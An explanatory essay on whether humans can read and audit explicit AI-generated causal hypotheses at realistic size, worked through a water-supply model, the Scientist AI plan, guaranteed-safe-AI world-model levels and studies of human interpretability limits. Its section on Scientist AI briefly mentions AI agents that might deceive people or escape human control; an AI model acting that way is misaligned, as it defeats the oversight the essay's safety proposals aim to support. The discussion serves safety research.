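# Whether people can still inspect an AI's explicit hypotheses at realistic size

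## What are explicit sampled hypotheses, and why would anyone want to read them?

An explicit hypothesis is a candidate account of how part of the world works, written as a causal graph, a program or a set of logical statements. Most current AI systems instead store what they have learned in the weights of a neural network, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit its data. People can test such a network by asking it questions, but they cannot read its assumptions from the weights. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed systems in which a neural network writes out its hypotheses about the world, usually several rival ones, so that people and computer programs can examine them before anyone acts on the predictions. This is clearly workable with a handful of variables, but a hypothesis about a complex environment may have millions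 of nodes or lines, and how much the explicit form helps at that size is an open question.

### A small model of a town's water supply

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For example, a graph for a town that gets its drinking water from one pumping station might have five variables, each true or false in a given week: the pump has failed, the pressure in the mains is low, a pipe leaks, the water is contaminated, and residents fall ill from drinking it. Pump failure has an arrow to low pressure, and so does a pipe leak, because a bad leak drains the mains. Low pressure and a leak each have an arrow to contamination, because pressure normally pushes water out through a crack, but when it drops, dirty groundwater can seep in. Contamination has an arrow to illness.

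The arrows only record what directly affects what. Each node also needs a mechanism, the rule that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose (all the numbers for the town are invented) that a pipe leaks in one week out of ten and that pressure is always low when the pump is off. Suppose also that low pressure and a leak together contaminate the water with probability 0.2, that nothing else contaminates it, and that contaminated water makes people ill with probability 0.5. The chance of illness in a week when the pump is off is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01.

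Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, give the general rule behind such sums. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product, over all nodes, of each node's probability given its parents, meaning its direct causes:

P(X₁, …, X_d) = ∏ₖ P(Xₖ | parents of Xₖ)

Even with only five true-or-false variables, the water graph needs 12 separate probabilities, whereas a full table needs 31. The rule requires a graph without loops, which is why researchers use the term "directed acyclic graph".

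A graph counts as causal, rather than as a record of what tends to occur together, because it supports interventions. *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (Gu, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines an intervention as a change to the mechanisms of the targeted nodes that leaves every other mechanism unchanged. A planned shutdown replaces the rule at the pump node with "off" and changes no other rule. If pumps in this town mostly failed during floods, and floods also dirtied the water, the raw records would make a planned shutdown look more dangerous than it is. A causal graph with a node for floods would correct this error.

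A probabilistic program expresses the same content in code that makes random choices. The town needs only five lines. One draws whether a pipe leaks, another sets the pressure from the state of the pump and the pipe, and so on down to illness. If someone runs the program a hundred thousand times with the pump switched off, about a thousand of the simulated weeks will include illness. Unlike a drawing, code can apply the same rule to every pipe in a city with a single loop. The same content can also be written as logical statements with probabilities, such as "if the pressure is low and a pipe leaks, the water becomes contaminated", with probability 0.2.

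### Weighing rival hypotheses

More than one graph usually fits the data. Some engineers might suspect that dirty water enters the mains by flowing backwards out of buildings and tanks, which requires low pressure but no leak. Their graph has no arrow from pipe leak to contamination, and contamination follows low pressure with probability 0.2 whether or not there is a leak. Under this backflow hypothesis, the chance of illness after a shutdown is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, ten times the figure under the leak hypothesis.

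Bayesian statistics weighs such rivals by their prior and their likelihood. The prior is the plausibility of a hypothesis before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded data if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two and rescaling, so that the weights of all the hypotheses sum to 1, yields the posterior. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, favour a prior that measures brevity, under which a hypothesis loses plausibility exponentially with the number of bits it takes to write down. In the usual version each extra bit halves the prior. Suppose that the additional arrow makes the leak hypothesis one bit longer, and that the town's maintenance records and water tests fit it better all the same:

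| | Leak hypothesis | Backflow hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows in the graph | 5 | 4 |
| Prior | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Likelihood of the town's records | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Posterior | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance of illness after a shutdown | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Contribution to the averaged risk | 0.007 | 0.030 |

The averaged risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.037. That is almost four times the figure from the favoured hypothesis alone, and four fifths of it comes from the hypothesis that is probably wrong. A council that refused any shutdown with a risk above 0.02 would refuse this one on the average, though it would have approved it on the favoured hypothesis alone. Bengio and colleagues want the average because ordinary training can leave a network with only one of several equally good explanations, and a missing explanation may be the one that predicts harm.

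### Drawing hypotheses with a neural network

With two hypotheses, anyone can do the sums by hand. But five nodes allow 29,281 loop-free graphs, and ten allow more than 4 × 10¹⁸, which is too many to list and weigh one by one. A neural sampler is a neural network that avoids listing them all by outputting hypotheses roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Of a thousand draws for the town, about 700 should be the leak graph and 300 the backflow graph.

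Deleu and colleagues built a sampler of this kind from a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a model that assembles an object piece by piece and is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. For the town, it would start with five nodes and no arrows. At each step, the network either adds one arrow or stops and returns the graph. A mask rules out arrows that are already present or would close a loop. A graph's score is its prior times its likelihood, so a perfectly trained network samples from the posterior without computing the weights of all the graphs.

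The training works on single steps. The leak graph is the backflow graph plus one arrow, so the network can pass through the backflow graph on its way to the leak graph. Out of every ten draws, seven should end at the leak graph and three at the backflow graph. Any of the leak graph's five arrows may have come last, and if the traffic divides evenly among these five routes, 1.4 of the seven draws arrive by way of the backflow graph. On reaching the backflow graph, then, the network must stop three times for every 1.4 times that it goes on. Deleu and colleagues write this balance as an equation and train the network to shrink the mismatch between its two sides:

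R(G′) · P_back(G | G′) · P(stop | G) = R(G) · P(G′ | G) · P(stop | G′)

Here R is the score, G′ is the graph G with one more arrow, and P_back is the share of the traffic into G′ that comes from G. If the equation holds at every possible step, the network samples graphs exactly in proportion to their scores.

Real training only approximates this. Deleu and colleagues found the approximation accurate on small graphs, where they could compare it with the exact posterior. Their sampler returned arrows without mechanisms. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on the method, describes a network that also samples the mechanisms' parameters. Size has been the harder limit. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried such samplers only on specialised theories, short enough for a network much smaller than those behind leading AI systems. Gu and colleagues have since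 tested a different Bayesian method, which is not a GFlowNet, on 1,000 variables. By their count, the largest tests of five earlier Bayesian methods used between 20 and 100. Their method assumes that the arrows run through a smaller number of shared groups. This assumption is common in work on genes but may suit other systems less well.

### What a reader could check

A water engineer who reads the two graphs can ask whether contamination really needs a leak, and can compare the 0.2 with past incidents. She may notice that neither graph has a node for chlorine dosing, which might prevent illness even when dirty water gets in. She can also see exactly where the hypotheses differ, so she knows to test the water in a district with low pressure and sound pipes. Contamination there would refute the leak hypothesis as it stands, because that hypothesis gives contamination without a leak a probability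 of zero.

Suppose the town had instead trained an ordinary neural network on the same records to output the chance of illness directly. It too might return 0.037. The engineer would find a matrix inside it with rows such as 0.83, −1.27, 0.05, and no entry that stands for the leak or for the assumption that contamination needs one. She could vary the inputs and watch the output change, but she could not tell from the matrix whether 0.037 reflects a well-established moderate risk or a disagreement between an explanation that implies low risk and one that implies high risk. Those situations call for different responses, since a cheap water test might settle the disagreement.

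Even in the small case, the engineer can't learn everything by reading the two graphs. They would not show a third hypothesis that the sampler never found. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good hypotheses to searching for mountains with only an altimeter. Unless the searcher visits every spot on the map, they can't be sure they have found every peak. The graphs also don't show their weights. To confirm the ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, the engineer would need the town's records and would have to recompute each graph's prior and likelihood.

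### The Scientist AI plan

Scientist AI is a plan for safer advanced AI in which readable hypotheses play a central part. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the founders of modern deep learning. The plan responds to the danger that AI agents, systems that pursue goals of their own accord, might deceive people or escape human control. It proposes instead a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. A world model generates causal hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. An inference machine, which is a neural network, answers questions by approximating the average over those hypotheses, as in the sum that gave 0.037. The system could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

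Bengio and colleagues consider it a core safety requirement that people understand why the system gives its answers. They expect the hypotheses to be readable, partly because the prior favours compact ones. They do not expect the inference machine to be readable, and compare it to a physicist who knows the laws of fluids but still judges by intuition how water will flow. A user who doubted an answer could ask for increasingly detailed explanations of any part of it. The plan also allows a hypothesis, as a last resort, to specify the parameters of a specialised machine-learned predictor. An otherwise readable graph of the water supply could then have a weight matrix at the contamination node.

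LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, has since published a design centred on a neural Predictor, a network that takes a question and returns a probability (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). For a given question, the system may also sample a few explanatory statements and average over them. A person could then read those statements but would not have a written model of the whole town.

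### A ladder of world models

A year before the Scientist AI plan, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems should have quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee requires a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Because the guarantee is worth little if the world model is wrong, they rank the ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

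| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system. |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People test whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans made, such as models from the scientific literature. |
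| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly the product of machine learning, that human experts in the field have audited in full. |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. |
| 5 | None. The safety specification has to hold in every possible world. |

Levels 2 and 3 both involve explicit causal models, but they differ greatly in what people have to do. Suppose the town's engineers had long believed the leak hypothesis and had written it down. At level 2, they would look up how much weight the sampler gives their model, find 0.7, and pass the sampler. Nobody would have to read the backflow hypothesis, which accounts for four fifths of the estimated risk. At level 3, experts would have to read both graphs, with nine arrows and 22 probabilities in all. That would take an afternoon for a town with five variables,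 and the work grows with every node.

Dalrymple and colleagues place neural samplers of causal hypotheses at level 2, or at level 4 if the resulting model passes additional checks. Programs written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Explicit form alone therefore gets a system to level 2, and reaching level 3 takes human work. They suggest making that work easier by favouring theories that can be translated into natural language and back with little error. This test would catch a hypothesis that no language can express, but it would pass one whose faithful translation runs to a million sentences.

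### Inspectable and auditable

Dalrymple and colleagues write of "human-inspectable" theories and "auditable" proof certificates. These are different properties, though arguments for explicit hypotheses often conflate them. A hypothesis is inspectable if a person can read and understand all of it, or a stated part, directly. It is auditable if an independent party can establish specific claims about it, by reading or by other means. The claim always has to be named, because a hypothesis may be auditable on whether illness after a shutdown stays below 5 per cent but not on whether its arrows are correct.

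Each property can occur without the other. The engineer can read every arrow of the leak graph, but if the town withholds its records, she cannot establish that the graph deserves a weight of 0.7. Nobody could read a model of a national water system with ten million nodes, but a program might still prove an upper limit on the probability of illness under that model and record the proof so that a second, simpler program can check it. If the experts' only method is reading, they cannot complete the full audit at level 3 unless the whole model is inspectable.

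So people may still be able to establish something about a hypothesis that is too large to read. But a successful audit does not give them what reading would. The engineer noticed the missing chlorine although no one had asked her about it. A program that proves an upper limit on illness checks only the limit it was given, and it would prove the same limit for the same model whether or not the omission mattered.

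## How large would a hypothesis about a rich world be?

The size of a hypothesis depends on how much of the world it covers and how it is written. A causal graph covering every household in a city can have a million nodes and tens of millions of probabilities, but a program of a few dozen lines can generate the same graph from a table of facts. The Scientist AI plan depends on hypotheses being compact in this way. There are good reasons to expect general rules to be compact, but much weaker reasons to expect a whole hypothesis about a city to be short.

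### A million nodes

Suppose the town grows into a city of 200,000 households, and the model has five true-or-false variables for each household: the pressure at the tap is low, the pipe to the house leaks, the tap water is contaminated, someone drinks it without boiling it, and someone falls ill. That makes one million nodes. If each node has five direct causes, some of them in neighbouring homes, the graph has five million arrows. Five true-or-false causes have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and each node's full table gives a probability for each combination, so the mechanisms need 32 million numbers. At 500 numbers to a page, they would fill 64,000 pages.

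A noisy-OR rule needs far fewer. It assumes that each cause can produce the effect by itself, with its own probability and independently of the others. The effect stays absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, and if a background term p₀, which covers everything outside the graph, fails too:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ), with i running over the causes that are present

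Suppose a burst main lowers the pressure at a tap with probability 0.5, heavy use next door lowers it with probability 0.2, and the background term is 0.01. If both causes are present, the probability of low pressure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.604. Each node now needs one number per cause and one for the background, so the city needs 6 million numbers. The difference grows with the number of causes. With ten causes per node, full tables would need about a billion numbers and noisy-OR rules 11 million.

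The noisy-OR rule can't express every mechanism, though. Under the leak hypothesis, neither low pressure alone nor a leak alone ever contaminates the water. The rule would have to give each cause a probability of zero, and would then predict no contamination when they occur together. Illness has the same problem because it requires both contaminated water and someone who drinks it. If those two nodes keep their full tables in every household, the total comes to 16.4 million.

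### Templates and the graphs they generate

Most of these numbers are repeats if the same physics holds in every household. A template states a rule once, for all households. One rule might give tap water a 0.2 probability of contamination whenever the pressure is low and the pipe leaks. Five such rules, even with full probability tables, contain 5 × 32 = 160 probabilities and fit into a few dozen lines of code. The program also needs a table of facts with one row per household. Each row might list the main that supplies the household, the next household upstream and the material of the pipe. A loop over the rows then generates all the nodes, arrows and probabilities.

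| Form of the same kind of model | Numbers in the mechanisms | What fixes the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Graph with full tables | 32,000,000 | 5,000,000 listed arrows |
| Graph with noisy-OR rules only | 6,000,000 | 5,000,000 listed arrows |
| Template with full tables | 160 | 600,000 entries in a table of facts |

The template is short because it treats households with the same entries alike. If one household in a hundred has something unusual, such as a private well, and each case needs its own line, the program gains 2,000 lines.

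Templates already work in small artificial worlds. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write models of Atari video games as hundreds of small Python programs, each covering one regularity. For example, one program might encode the rule that touching any skull kills the player. The system was given a demonstration of less than a minute of ordinary Pong, then played a version with three balls and three opponents. It lost by about 14 points on average, whereas random play lost by 20, so the rules carried over to the extra objects at least in part.

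### The argument for compactness

If the sampler's language allows both templates and arrow-by-arrow lists, the brevity prior gives almost all of the probability to the template. Bengio and colleagues point out that ten unnecessary bits divide a hypothesis's prior by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In the city, an arrow-by-arrow list takes about 20 bits per arrow to name the cause among a million nodes, or 100 million bits in all. The template's table of facts has 600,000 entries of at most 18 bits each, or less than 11 million bits in all.

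Bengio and colleagues also argue that the laws of a system are usually much shorter than the calculations that answer questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but perfect play is beyond any computer, and strong play takes a large neural network. The equations of physics are short, but calculating the properties of a single molecule may require a computationally intensive simulation. In the city, the template fits on a page or two, but finding the most probable burst main after 300 reports of illness requires summing over an astronomical number of combinations of leaks and pressures. In the plan, the inference machine does that work. The hypotheses should resemble scientific explanations, because the prior favours many simple mechanisms with few variables each.

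Recent work on games supports the part about laws. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four from the rules and some sample play, and the refined programs correctly predicted the result of every move tested. All the experiments cost about $2 in total. A search algorithm that used the Connect Four program beat the same language model, which played without the program, by 29 games to 1. But people invented these games with short rules so that others could learn them, and no city was designed that way.

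"Short" can also mean short compared with training data or short enough for a person to read. Bengio and colleagues illustrate how compact a world model could be by observing that Wikipedia, or even the whole scientific literature, is small next to the training data of current language models. That comparison is relevant to how much data a system needs, but it doesn't show that a person could read the model, since no one could finish reading either Wikipedia or the scientific literature.

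### Facts that no law contains

Particular facts do not compress as laws do. Even a perfect model of physics, Dalrymple and colleagues note, could not tell us whether a molecule is toxic to people, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics. The city has the same difficulty with its pipes. Suppose that 2,000 of the 200,000 homes have lead pipes, scattered without any pattern. No rule can generate the list, and the shortest possible encoding takes about

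200,000 × (−0.01 · log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 · log₂ 0.99) ≈ 16,000 bits.

A hypothesis could instead state that one home in a hundred has a lead pipe and leave open which ones. That takes a single line, but it gives every home the same risk.

Under the brevity prior, adding a fact to a hypothesis makes it more probable only if the fact raises the likelihood by a larger factor than it lowers the prior. Naming one home among 200,000 takes 17.6 bits, which divides the prior by 200,000. Suppose a water test during low pressure finds contamination with probability 0.2 if the home's pipe is cracked and 0.001 if it is sound. Each positive test is then 200 times as likely under a hypothesis that says the pipe is cracked. Two positive tests give a factor of 40,000, which is too small to offset the longer description, but a third raises it to 8 million, which is more than enough. The favoured hypothesis therefore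 grows as the city tests more water, and in a well-monitored city it would include a great many such details.

The Atari results show that a program can be too short to describe its world correctly. WorldCoder, a system from 2024, has a language model write its world model as one Python program. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran it on the game Montezuma's Revenge, it produced fewer than 100 lines, which wrongly implied that the character could fly around the map. Their own system produced more than 4,000 lines and captured how platforms and ladders limit movement. It predicted the next state of the game correctly in 31 per cent of 1,000 random frames, against 10 per cent for WorldCoder. The 4,000 lines cover only part of one old video game, although they are not a minimum, because the system drops programs that receive little weight without looking for the shortest adequate set.

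### Why the shortest version may be hard to read

Making a hypothesis shorter can make it harder to read. A compressed file holds the same text as the original in fewer bits, but people can't read it. Renaming a variable from "tap_pressure_low" to "a" shortens the city's program without changing its predictions, but hides what the variable means. Shortening can also remove useful concepts. If no records measure pressure or contamination, a rule that leads directly from pump failure to illness may be shorter than one that includes both as intermediate steps. It would fit the records equally well, but the water engineer could no longer use it to ask whether contamination requires a leak.

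The size of a hypothesis depends heavily on the language the sampler uses, because a concept that is short in one language may be long in another. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question but do not settle it. A language with terms for pipes, pumps and pressure would make an engineer's explanation short, but someone would have to supply the right terms for every subject.

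Hypotheses written in plain English can fail to state general rules when the system has no preference for short ones. In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) had a small language model write hypotheses about a text game with four types of object, including water and plants. The system gave every hypothesis the same prior, whatever its length, and kept those that helped the language model predict what would happen next. When the training data matched the test, the model's top three predictions included the correct result of watering a seed in 94 per cent of cases, up from zero without hypotheses. However, some of the hypotheses quoted observed examples instead of stating rules, and success on this task fell to zero when the researchers changed the game's wording. Levy and colleagues suggest that favouring short hypotheses could lead to more abstract ones, though they also blame the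 language model's limited ability. A preference for brevity may well move a system from examples towards rules, but it can't ensure that people will understand those rules.

### Many theories instead of one

Limited computing power also makes hypotheses longer. A system must calculate a theory's likelihood to weigh it, and for some theories the exact calculation isn't feasible. Bengio and colleagues expect approximations to understate the likelihood of such theories, which shifts the estimated posterior towards rougher theories that are easier to compute with. In their example, a system would therefore use approximations from chemistry for large molecules instead of the equations of quantum physics, and concepts from biology for still larger systems.

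A few equations describe how water flows through any pipe, but solving them for the city's whole network under thousands of scenarios might take too much computation. The system might then use one rough rule for old iron mains on hills and another for new estates. An engineer may find these local rules easier to follow than the equations, since they resemble her own rules of thumb. But the hypothesis must also state where each rule applies, so it grows with the number of special conditions.

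Moreover, the posterior covers many hypotheses. If the engineer cannot tell from the records whether a leak or backflow is the right explanation in each of 20 districts, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions of the city's model. The engineer could replace them with 20 questions, each with its own probability, only if the answers are independent. If one contractor laid the pipes in six of the districts, the leak explanation may be right in all six or in none, and six separate probabilities would not show this. In *SVI-DAG*, Zinage (2026) criticises recent Bayesian methods for ignoring such dependencies between arrows and proposes a method that includes them.

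More data will not always reduce the number of rival hypotheses. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) tested whether the permitted experiments could determine the unknown constants in 62 small systems of equations. The initial data were enough for 60 systems, and adding one more starting condition would have been enough for another. No permitted experiment could determine the constants of the last system, an electrical circuit. Those rivals differed only in their constants, but in two simulated worlds from another benchmark, the permitted experiments could not separate competing explanations either. All 15 AI models that predicted the motion accurately in those worlds failed the test of explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where the experiments could separate the explanations.

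### Allowing a set of behaviours

People are probably the hardest part of a city to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they say such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest that the world model could instead give a set of behaviours that each person might show, without assigning them probabilities. A safety claim then has to hold for every behaviour in the set.

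A model can be much shorter if it leaves some outcomes open. Whether a household boils its water after an official warning may depend on its members' language, age and trust, and on whether any of them have heard the warning. A model that predicts the choice would need all of this information for 200,000 households. A model that leaves the choice open needs only one line, "any household may boil its water or not."

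The one-line version gives a looser bound. Under the backflow hypothesis, the risk of illness after a shutdown is 0.10 for people who drink the water unboiled. If an accurate model predicted that 90 per cent of households would boil their water, the average risk per household would be 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. With the one-line version, a guarantee has to cover the case in which nobody boils it, so the upper bound is 0.10. The council, with its limit of 0.02, would refuse a shutdown that the accurate model would have let it approve. The city could lower the bound to 0.015 by assuming that at least 85 per cent of households boil their water, but it would need evidence for that figure, and the guarantee would fail if fewer did.

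Dalrymple and colleagues would allow one model to combine both approaches, with precise models of engineered parts, such as pumps, next to looser models of people. How loose a model can be depends on its use. The Atari system spreads its predictions over too many possible futures because an exact simulation would be too hard to learn. For example, it predicts a generic downward path when the character lands. Adding constraints that ruled out impossible scenes raised a planner's successes in Montezuma's Revenge from 2 in 9 attempts to 5 in 9, though the accuracy of the next-step predictions hardly changed. Nine attempts are few, but the result suggests that ruling out impossible scenes can matter more than predicting each step exactly.

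Some critics object that the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open how large such a model would be, because the dangerous system might store its model in billions of network weights.

### How far samplers and program writers have come

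Current methods produce causal graphs far smaller than the city's. In 2022, Deleu and colleagues tested their sampler on simulated data with up to 50 variables and on real measurements of 11 proteins. On the proteins, its arrow probabilities scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect separation of true arrows from absent ones. Six other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The reference graph may itself be incomplete, and data from interventions raised the sampler's score to 0.70. Even so, the number of variables a method can handle is a poor guide to whether its graphs are right.

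The design also scales badly to unfolded graphs because the sampler's network takes every possible arrow as a separate input. That means 2,500 inputs for 50 variables and a trillion for a million variables. To model a city, such a sampler would have to generate templates instead of individual arrows.

Three years later, *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) still used 50 variables as a test of scale, and on the denser graphs the methods differed little in how well they recovered the structure. The largest tests of 2026 reach 1,000 variables, both in the work of Gu and colleagues and in *CauScale*, by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026). *CauScale* used a neural network trained on graphs of up to 500 nodes. The network scored 99.6 per cent for ranking true arrows above absent ones on data like its training data, and 84.4 per cent on data of other kinds.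 That score does not measure whether rival graphs receive the right weights. *DCD-PFN* (2026) argues that learning the full graph directly is often too hard, so its method first learns only the neighbourhood of one chosen variable.

Systems that write programs can describe richer worlds, but they usually don't estimate a posterior over possible models. The 4,000 lines for Montezuma's Revenge form a single model, with weights chosen to fit the data as closely as possible, and the system does not sample alternatives. It is also given a list of the objects in each frame, so it doesn't have to identify ladders from pixels. Piriyakulkij and colleagues consider it intractable to find a monolithic program even for Atari games, let alone for the real world.

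Work in 2026 has extended the approach without removing these limits. The system in *Mind-Studio* writes a game model as a Python program and tests candidate programs on held-out recordings of play. In *Code World Model*, a coding agent maintains the rules of an open visual world as persistent code, while a neural network produces the images, so only part of the model is explicit. A 2026 survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, describes world models in code as verifiable and reusable, but each specific to one environment.

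The Scientist AI plan requires a system that can both form long, structured hypotheses and give sound weights to rival ones. Shetty and Braga-Neto describe one system, the Model Discovery Agent, that keeps a posterior over readable models of physical laws. The 1,000-variable results do not come from the samplers that Bengio and colleagues prefer, which they acknowledge had handled only short, specialised theories. Nobody has yet sampled hypotheses for a world as rich as a city, so how long a working Scientist AI's hypotheses would be remains a matter of argument.

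## How much of a graph or program can a person read and understand?

In experiments, people have worked accurately with up to ten written rules but struggled to follow drawn graphs of 50 to 100 nodes. Experts with time and good tools can surely manage more, and programmers read long programs. But reading all of a model the size of the city's would take years, and people can miss faults even in a short model they can see in full.

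### A test for understanding

People may be wrong when they say they understand a model, so researchers look for a test. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes one called simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to its prediction. The water engineer can do this with the town's leak hypothesis, because predicting the risk after a shutdown takes only one short multiplication. Lipton doesn't set an exact limit for "reasonable time" but argues that human abilities keep the possible limits within several orders of magnitude of each other. Nobody could work through the 32 million probabilities in the city's full tables in any reasonable time.

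Lipton adds that size can refer to the whole model or to the calculation behind one prediction. A decision tree, which asks one yes-or-no question at each branch, can have a million end points and reach any of them in 20 questions. A person could check one of its predictions in a minute or two and know almost nothing about the rest. Checking one prediction from a causal graph often takes more work, because the risk in one household depends on the pressure next door and in the mains upstream, and anyone without readings for those variables has to sum over every value they might take.

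For these reasons, Lipton denies that rule lists, decision trees or linear formulas are interpretable by nature. A long rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also describes a weaker property, decomposability, which requires each part of a model to have an intuitive meaning. The city's graph could be decomposable without being simulatable, because the engineer could explain any one node but not work through them all.

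Researchers still design models around how much a person can follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees so that a person can simulate them. That works for subjects that a small tree can describe, but capping the size of the city's model would remove households or causes from it.

Asking people whether they find a model clear is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict its outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people made such predictions with the help of five kinds of explanation, and their ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. Language models can't simply replace the human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation, in which case a correct prediction is weak evidence that the explanation was clear.

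### Short lists of rules

The best format for a small model seems to depend on the task. In a 2011 experiment on credit scoring, Huysmans and colleagues found that participants preferred decision tables to other formats, such as trees and rules, and were more accurate with them. An earlier study of games found that users preferred trees to tables. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) cite both studies in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*.

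Lage and colleagues then measured the effect of length, using rule lists of 2, 5 or 10 lines. The rules described the food or medicine that suited various aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation, or say whether a changed observation would alter the verdict. The researchers recruited 150 people online for each of six experiments and kept 52 to 70 of them, mainly because the others failed the practice questions.

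Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six seconds. Accuracy showed no clear trend with length. People generally took longer and made more errors on questions about a changed observation than on predictions. This matters for the town council, which wants to know what would change if it switched off the pump.

The steady accuracy is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The participants had passed a test, were told to put accuracy before speed, and could scan for the one line that applied. Ten lines is also very short. If each line still took one second at a million lines, which nobody has tested, a single question would take 278 hours.

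Contrary to ordinary programming advice, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when each rule spelled out a shared concept than when a separate line defined and named it. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the lists harder to scan. But those lists had only four rules. In a long program, repeating the definition of contamination everywhere it is used would add thousands of lines, so names probably become more useful as the program grows.

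### Drawn graphs

People reach their limit sooner when they have to trace connections through a drawing. Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, showed 22 people with a background in computer science 42 graphs of 25 to 175 nodes. In each graph, the researchers highlighted two nodes and asked how many others lay on the shortest path between them. Participants could answer "unsure". They were wrong or unsure more than half the time once a graph reached a certain size, which depended on how many links it had:

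| Links per node | Size at which most answers were wrong or "unsure" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 nodes |
| 4 | 75 nodes |
| 6 | 50 nodes |

People did no better than chance on graphs of 75 or more nodes with six links per node. Their brain activity and pupil size increased with difficulty at first and then fell, probably because they gave up on the hardest graphs.

The city's graph has five arrows per node, so on these results an engineer would start to fail at between 50 and 75 nodes, which covers only 10 to 15 of the city's 200,000 households. But participants in the experiment worked by eye. They could not filter the graph or highlight a node's neighbours, and a computer can find the shortest path in an instant. The result rules out printing the graph and looking at it, but it is weaker evidence about an engineer who uses software to display only the causes of one node. *Exploring the Limits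 of Complexity* (2018), a survey of earlier experiments on graph drawings, found that researchers had rarely tested the limits of size directly.

### A visible fault that people miss

The case for reading hypotheses depends on people noticing what is wrong with them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants used a formula with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. In each group, half could see how much the formula added for each input, and half saw only its predictions. Both formulas predicted the same price for almost all the apartments.

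As expected, people who could see the two-input formula were best at guessing what it would predict. By Lipton's test, they understood it better than the others. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than the others did, although the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not, even though the formula showed its cause.

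Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd apartment. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual combination, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, and those who could see the model's formula corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments.

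These participants were not property experts, and an experienced engineer might do better with a water model. But to notice the missing chlorine, she would need the kind of attention that failed in these experiments. The experiments suggest two easy precautions. She could list the causes of illness she expects before she opens the graph, and software could mark the households with unusual combinations of facts.

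### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, argued that people can use machine-made knowledge only if it falls within a "human window", with few enough rules to remember and few enough steps to carry out. A table that lists the best move for every chess position requires too much memory, and a short program that searches all possible continuations requires too much calculation. The city's model can fall outside the window in either form. It is too long to remember when written out arrow by arrow, and although the template is short enough, answering questions from it can take too much calculation.

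Michie also set a demanding standard for machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues explain in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). A system meets it only if its predictions improve, its hypotheses are symbolic, and people who study those hypotheses perform better themselves. The researchers tested this with logic programs, which consist of if-then rules. Participants could not learn one relational concept from examples alone, but they applied it correctly after reading a learning system's definition of it. This is good evidence that a machine-written hypothesis can teach people something they would not find in the data themselves.

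In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that comprehension depended on a program's complexity and on whether it contained concepts without meaningful names. So if a sampler invents a useful concept but labels it "p17", the reader has to work out what it means.

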